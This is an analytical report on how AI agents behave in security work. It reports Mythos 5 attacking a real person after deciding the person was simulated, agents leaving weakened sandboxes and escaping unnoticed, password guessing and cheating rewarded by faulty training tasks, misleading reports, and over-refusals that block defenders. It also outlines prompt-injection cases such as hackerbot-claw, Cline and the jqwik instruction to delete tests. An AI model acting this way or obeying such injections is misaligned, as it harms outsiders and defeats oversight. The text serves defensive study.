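In August, AISI said it could not be certain when the agent understood it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. The evidence at that point was mixed. Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", which suggested it might have taken them for simulated characters.

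Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the record of the most serious run up to just before the agent submitted its malicious code, and condensed it into a summary, as software routinely does when an agent's history grows too long. They edited the summary to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue the task with simulated tool results, and separately asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

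After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet when it continued the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even after 16 edits. Five of the other six models in this experiment also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people.

A mistaken belief about the maintainer therefore doesn't seem to fully explain the behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue the task. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all of which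 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

Mythos 5 treated part of the real world as a simulation and used that to justify an attack, which is nearly the opposite of what sandbox-aware malware does. An operator therefore can't rely on an agent to behave more carefully once its actions have real consequences.

The same experiment suggests that an explicit prohibition would have made an attack much less likely. When the researchers added a section to the edited summary telling the model not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples, down from every sample. With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 30%. An operator would normally put such a rule in the main instructions, where the model might follow it more consistently.

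Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated security challenges to see whether the behaviour was specific to this incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra and 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while later Claude models rarely or never did. The 60% isn't comparable with the 21% in AISI's original test, because every simulated challenge began with a summary of failed attempts. GPT-6 Astra's result is especially hard to interpret because the model wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

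These experiments can't establish what Mythos 5 believed in July. They depend heavily on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, which the researchers could not independently verify, and they cover only security challenges. But the model's statements differed enough from its actions that asking an agent whether an action is acceptable is a poor test of whether it will take that action.

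### Reviews and changes since July

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the model's behaviour. AISI ran the test that went wrong and worked closely with Anthropic on the investigation, though Anthropic calls AISI's report independent. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for an outside review. METR staff also took part in the investigation at OpenAI.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. In AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, it announced that it had made the three changes it promised in August and could resume most of its evaluation work:

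- It has tightened its controls on internet access. Its August report said that staff would have to justify such access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default.
- It has introduced monitoring that watches an evaluation as it runs. The August plan was for this to flag or block actions outside the test.
- It has reassessed how it designs evaluations and their environments. It had promised to check that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route.

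Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that a lack of monitoring was the common failure in the incidents at AISI and the AI companies. That slightly oversimplifies what happened, because AISI's general monitoring detected the Tor traffic, but late, and OpenAI had alerts but did not act on them in time.

Motivated reasoning could also make monitoring less reliable. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably have missed similar behaviour by Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning appeared to justify its actions. A monitor that checks whether the target belongs to the test would be harder to mislead than one that relies on the agent's explanation.

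The network controls may well matter more. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack in the simulated challenges, the main stated reason was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to create an account. AISI (2026) now says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. The Australian government warns in *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

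Stricter controls make a test less realistic, just as malware may do less in a laboratory without internet access. Dan Lahav is chief executive of Irregular, the testing company involved in Anthropic's and Meta's incidents. In Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), he argues that some models may need controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet, to show what they can do. His argument is reasonable if "controlled" means that software limits what agents can do online and someone is ready to stop them.

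## What training has changed in agents' conduct

Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in AISI's test. Network controls can stop an agent from doing this, and its developer can also try to train it not to. Four of a malware analyst's habits matter most for an agent that reviews hostile code. It should treat text in a sample as data, run the sample only for a good reason, stay inside the laboratory, and report what it did not test. Developers have published much more about treating text as data and staying inside the laboratory than about when to run a sample.

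### Training tasks and the habits they reward

Developers shape much of an agent's conduct through reinforcement learning. They build practice tasks, or environments, each with a computer to work on and a grader that scores the result. Training makes the model more likely to repeat behavior that scored well. To teach resistance to prompt injection, for example, a developer can plant an instruction in a file and give a high score only if the agent finishes the user's task without obeying the planted instruction.

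Faulty training tasks can teach agents the wrong habits, as OpenAI found when its training rewarded agents for probing their environment. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's tests of the new models, describes a similar fault. Some training tasks opened on a login screen without giving the model a password. These tasks favoured models that guessed common passwords or, in more extreme cases, created new access keys for themselves.

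Anthropic then built a test with login screens that had not appeared in training. Every Claude model in the comparison tried to guess a password in every run, and Mythos 5.1 attempted something more serious in about 20% of runs. An agent with this habit might well try a password it found in a suspect project, whereas an analyst would only record it.

After this discovery, Anthropic audited all the training tasks in which a model operates a computer through its screen. About half rewarded such hacking or made it possible. The company removed those tasks from future training until it can improve them, and added others that discourage the behaviour. Its earlier checks had missed the problem partly because they used older models that weren't capable enough to find the shortcuts.

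Anthropic also used AI classifiers to look for misconduct in records of the training. The table shows the share of training episodes with each behaviour, on tasks that allow comparison between models.

| Behaviour | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Earlier Claude models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cheating that earned a reward | about 0.06% | 0.12% to 0.44% |
| Attempted cheating | about 20% | up to about 28% |
| Final report contradicts what the model did | 0.18% | 0.16% to 0.59% |
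| Misuse of credentials, or a search for them | 0% | below 0.01% |

Rewarded cheating has become rare, but attempts are still common. Anthropic cautions that whether an attempt is misconduct often depends on context. The credential figures also depend heavily on the tasks. The rate was 0.43% across all of Mythos 5.1's training, which included newer tasks, but 100% in the login test. A low average is therefore weak evidence of what a model will do when a missing password blocks its work.

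### Planted instructions that Claude Code refused

In the last week of February 2026, an AI bot attacked well-known open-source projects through a GitHub account named hackerbot-claw. Sharma (2026) made the campaign public in *hackerbot-claw*. The bot exploited GitHub Actions, the service that runs a project's automated jobs, such as when somebody proposes a code change. It ran its own code in several projects' jobs and stole a credential that allowed changes to one of GitHub's most popular repositories. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) reports that the account described itself as a security research agent running on a Claude model.

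One of the projects used Claude Code to review proposed changes. The bot replaced the contents of the project's instruction file for its AI agent with hostile instructions. Pillar Security, a security company, reports that Claude Code recognised the injection and refused to follow it, all within 82 seconds. This is a harder case than a comment buried in a program, because a coding agent is normally supposed to follow that file. The agent had to judge whether the project's owners would plausibly have written the instructions.

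Pillar Security may give the model too much credit when it calls the refusal the only control in the campaign that stopped an attack as it happened. Datadog, one of the targets, wrote that the campaign validated defences Datadog already had. According to sysdesign-wiki, a technical wiki that summarises Datadog's account, a separate AI detector caught the first of two attacks on the company and Claude's review tool blocked the second.

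Another Claude-based tool failed in the same month. The makers of Cline, a coding assistant, used Claude to sort user reports. Tenki, a company that sells a competing code reviewer, describes how an attacker put an injection in the title of one report, stole a publishing credential and released an unauthorised version of Cline. That version installed only a harmless AI agent and was gone within eight hours, but the same access could have delivered malware to everyone who updated.

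The jqwik case involved a legitimate developer, the maintainer of this library for testing Java programs, who objected to its use by AI coding agents. Version 1.10.0, released on 25 May, included an instruction for agents to delete jqwik tests and code (Snyk, *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding*, 2026). A person watching the tests run would not see the instruction, but a tool that captured the raw output would pass it to the agent.

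*Fed up with vibe coders, dev sneaks data-nuking prompt injection* reports that Ramon Batllet, a Java developer who used the library, found the message and said Claude had flagged the instruction without following it. Batllet accepted that developers may exclude AI agents from their software but questioned the ethics of such a destructive instruction. The hostile text appeared only when the tests ran, so an agent that had carefully read the project's own source code beforehand would still have had to treat the test output as untrusted.

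Other agents may have obeyed the instruction. The Executive Brief's *Jqwik’s May 25 stdout order wiped bot-made tests* reports that developers who used AI agents saw tests disappear. But that account comes from a news aggregator, while Snyk describes what could have happened to affected projects. It isn't clear how many agents obeyed, or which ones.

Both of Claude's refusals involved text that openly gave the agent orders, but attackers can make a request look much more ordinary. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) records that in June, researchers at Mozilla's 0DIN programme got Claude Code to run malicious commands from a repository that contained no obviously malicious code. AI Now's attack in July also succeeded against newer Claude models. Training seems to have made Claude better at spotting a suspicious instruction than at recognising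 that a routine-looking step will start a hostile program.

### Why a low success rate can be too high

Individual cases can't show how often an agent resists prompt injection, so developers measure it with large numbers of artificial attacks. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company. Digital Applied (2026), citing the June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reported that adaptive attacks in a programming test with 200 attempts per scenario succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8. An adaptive attacker changes the text in response to earlier failures, so this test is harder than one that uses a fixed list of messages.

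Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. Opus 5 had withstood all 720 of Trajectory Labs' attempts in auto mode. But the card also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions.

Even a low rate gives an attacker good odds after enough attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

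$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is $1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%$. The next table shows this probability for the 1% rate and the two published rates, assuming the published rates are per attempt.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.41% | 4% | 34% | 56% |
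| 1% | 10% | 63% | 87% |
| 2.09% | 19% | 88% | 99% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. The same text may fail against the same model for the same reason each time, while an attacker who learns from each failure could do better than the figures in the table. Attackers can also spread their attempts across many victims. Someone who plants a message in a popular package may get hundreds of attempts without extra work, because many different agents will read it.

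The 63% figure also depends on nobody reacting to the 99 failures. Claude reported the planted instruction in the jqwik case, and a person who sees such a warning can withdraw the package or block its author before the next attempt. If the agent ignores an injection without reporting it, or nobody at the laboratory reads the warning, the attacker can try again.

The acceptable rate depends on what a hijacked agent could do. On a disposable machine with no outbound network access, a 1% chance of running a hostile command may be acceptable, since analysts already run hostile programs there. The same chance would be far too high for an agent that holds the credential for publishing a widely used package.

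### Running code without a good reason

None of these rates measures how readily an agent runs a suspect program. The prompt injection tests measure how often the attacker's text succeeds, so an agent could score perfectly on them and still run every unfamiliar program it reviews.

Caution about running hostile code is probably harder to train than resistance to prompt injection, because the right choice depends on the circumstances. Running a sample is good practice in a disposable virtual machine but a serious mistake on a developer's laptop. Ordinary programming tasks also encourage a model to run code, since that is usually the quickest way to check whether a change works. OpenAI's reviewer became more accurate when it could run code, so training an agent not to run code would probably make it a worse reviewer.

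A developer would also have to train the model to act on its doubts, since the models in AI Now's test did not act on theirs. Until someone measures whether such training works, an operator has little basis for leaving the decision to the model.

### Staying inside a weakened sandbox

Developers have measured more directly whether agents stay within their limits. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a November test in which Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox. Mythos 5, which took most of the unsanctioned actions at AISI, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

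That is a fall of more than 90% in a few months, although the difference between the two newer models is too small to mean much. The fall is consistent with *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026), which describes the model as much less likely than other recent models to act outside the boundaries it is given. Anthropic had also widened its tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents.

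The remaining 3% still matters at scale, because a company that ran 1,000 reviews under similar conditions would expect about 31 cases. Most reviews wouldn't offer the agent such an easy way out, but an operator can't know in advance which ones will.

In an earlier case, an outside tester gave Fable 5.1 a sandbox and let it send code to a compiler on an external system. A compiler is a routine tool that translates source code into a runnable form. In one of thousands of trials, the model used it to retrieve files it should not have been able to reach. The tester then found that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity because the models did not hide what they did or alter anything outside the test. It concluded that models without clear instructions about a task's boundaries will use every tool they have, sometimes in surprising ways.

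Clear boundaries help only if the agent knows who may change them. In Anthropic's simulated scenarios, Mythos 5.1 was more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. When an agent is reviewing malware, such a claim could come from the sample itself.

### Agents that suspect a test

Mythos 5.2's rate may be low partly because it suspected it was being tested. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that in 96% of test cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Sandbox-aware malware creates a similar problem, because the absence of malicious behavior in a sandbox is weak evidence that the program is harmless elsewhere.

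A rough calculation shows how much this could affect the result. Suppose that the model had the same suspicion in 96% of Anthropic's scenarios. Let $a$ be its rate of misconduct when it suspects a test, and $b$ its rate when it doesn't. Then

$$0.031 = 0.96\,a + 0.04\,b.$$

If suspecting a test makes no difference, the model misbehaves 3.1% of the time whether or not it suspects one. If it never misbehaves when it suspects a test, it misbehaves about 78% of the time when it doesn't. It could also misbehave only when it suspects a test, which is more plausible than it sounds because Mythos 5 justified attacking its target on the grounds that the target was simulated.

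The 78% is an extreme case, and the two figures come from different tests. The model also only considered that it might be in a test, which is different from believing that it was. But the calculation shows that the 3.1% isn't enough to establish how Mythos 5.2 behaves when it thinks its actions are real.

Other evidence suggests that suspicion doesn't explain the whole improvement. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measurement made with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's simulated scenarios, a judge found that awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, which did almost as well as Mythos 5.2 in the weakened sandbox, and 32% for Opus 5. If awareness were the main reason for good conduct, one might expect Mythos 5.2 to have outperformed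 Opus 5.5 by more. This argument is weak because the measurement came from different scenarios.

cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic reports how often awareness occurs but offers little or no estimate of how it changes behaviour, in either direction or size. The question also divides the organisations that investigated the AISI incident. Newer models behaved better in their simulations, and according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether training or test awareness was the reason.

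Developers can make tests harder to recognise. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises software builders to use realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal a test. Malware analysts similarly add documents and a browsing history to a sandbox to make it realistic. But attackers keep finding new signs of a sandbox to look for, and a capable model can presumably notice signs of a test that nobody programmed it to check.

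Good conduct in a test is therefore weaker evidence than bad conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence of a problem even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The 39% result shows operators that the model will leave its sandbox, and the newer model's 3.1% gives them a reason to prefer that model but not to remove the barriers.

AISI also had models try to leave a sandbox in a simulated test, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Another program watched the models' actions but could not read their reasoning. The pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, refused in 64% of runs. When it tried to leave the weakest sandbox, it got out without triggering an alarm in 45% of attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

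If the refusal rate was the same in that sandbox, the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs ($0.36 \times 0.45$). The refusals show that training can restrain an agent even when someone asks it to escape. But when the model doesn't refuse, it is also better at escaping unnoticed, so each failure to refuse could do more harm. The monitoring program caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

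### Reports that leave out obstacles

Analysts should report what they could not test. Models have become more honest about their work in some respects. Digital Applied cites a test in which Fable 5 summarized its code dishonestly 4.6% of the time, down from 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. In Anthropic's training records, final reports clearly contradicted the model's actions in well under 1% of episodes.

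A report can also mislead by leaving something out, which would be a serious fault in a security review. Suppose an agent can't unpack one of a program's twenty files, finds nothing wrong with the other nineteen and reports that it found no malicious behaviour. The statement is true, but a reader will probably assume it covers the whole program, and the packed file is the most likely place for malicious code. A classifier that looks for contradictions between the report and the agent's actions would miss the omission. Comparing the report with a log of failed commands and unopened files is more reliable, because the log includes them even if the agent doesn't mention them.

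### Refusals that hinder defenders

Training and safeguards that keep a model from helping attackers can also stop it from helping their victims. When Hugging Face's responders were investigating the July break-in, a hosted model's safeguards blocked them. They turned to an open model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

Providers can have difficulty telling a defender's request from an attacker's, because an investigator has to show the model the same hostile commands and exploit code that an attacker might want help with. Malware authors already exploit this by adding text about nuclear weapons to their files so that a model will refuse to analyse them.

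Anthropic has tried to reduce the problem with narrower safeguards and special access. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that the company considers the newer version's safeguards equally robust. When Fable blocks such a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Organisations can also apply to use Mythos, which has the same underlying model as Fable but looser restrictions on security work.

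Making a model more willing to help defenders can also make it more willing to help attackers. In tests without its production safeguards, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model Anthropic evaluated, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Verified access partly avoids this conflict because the provider checks who is asking, but a company in the middle of a break-in may not have time to apply. An incident response team would do better to arrange access beforehand and test it on an old case, with an open model ready in case the hosted one refuses.
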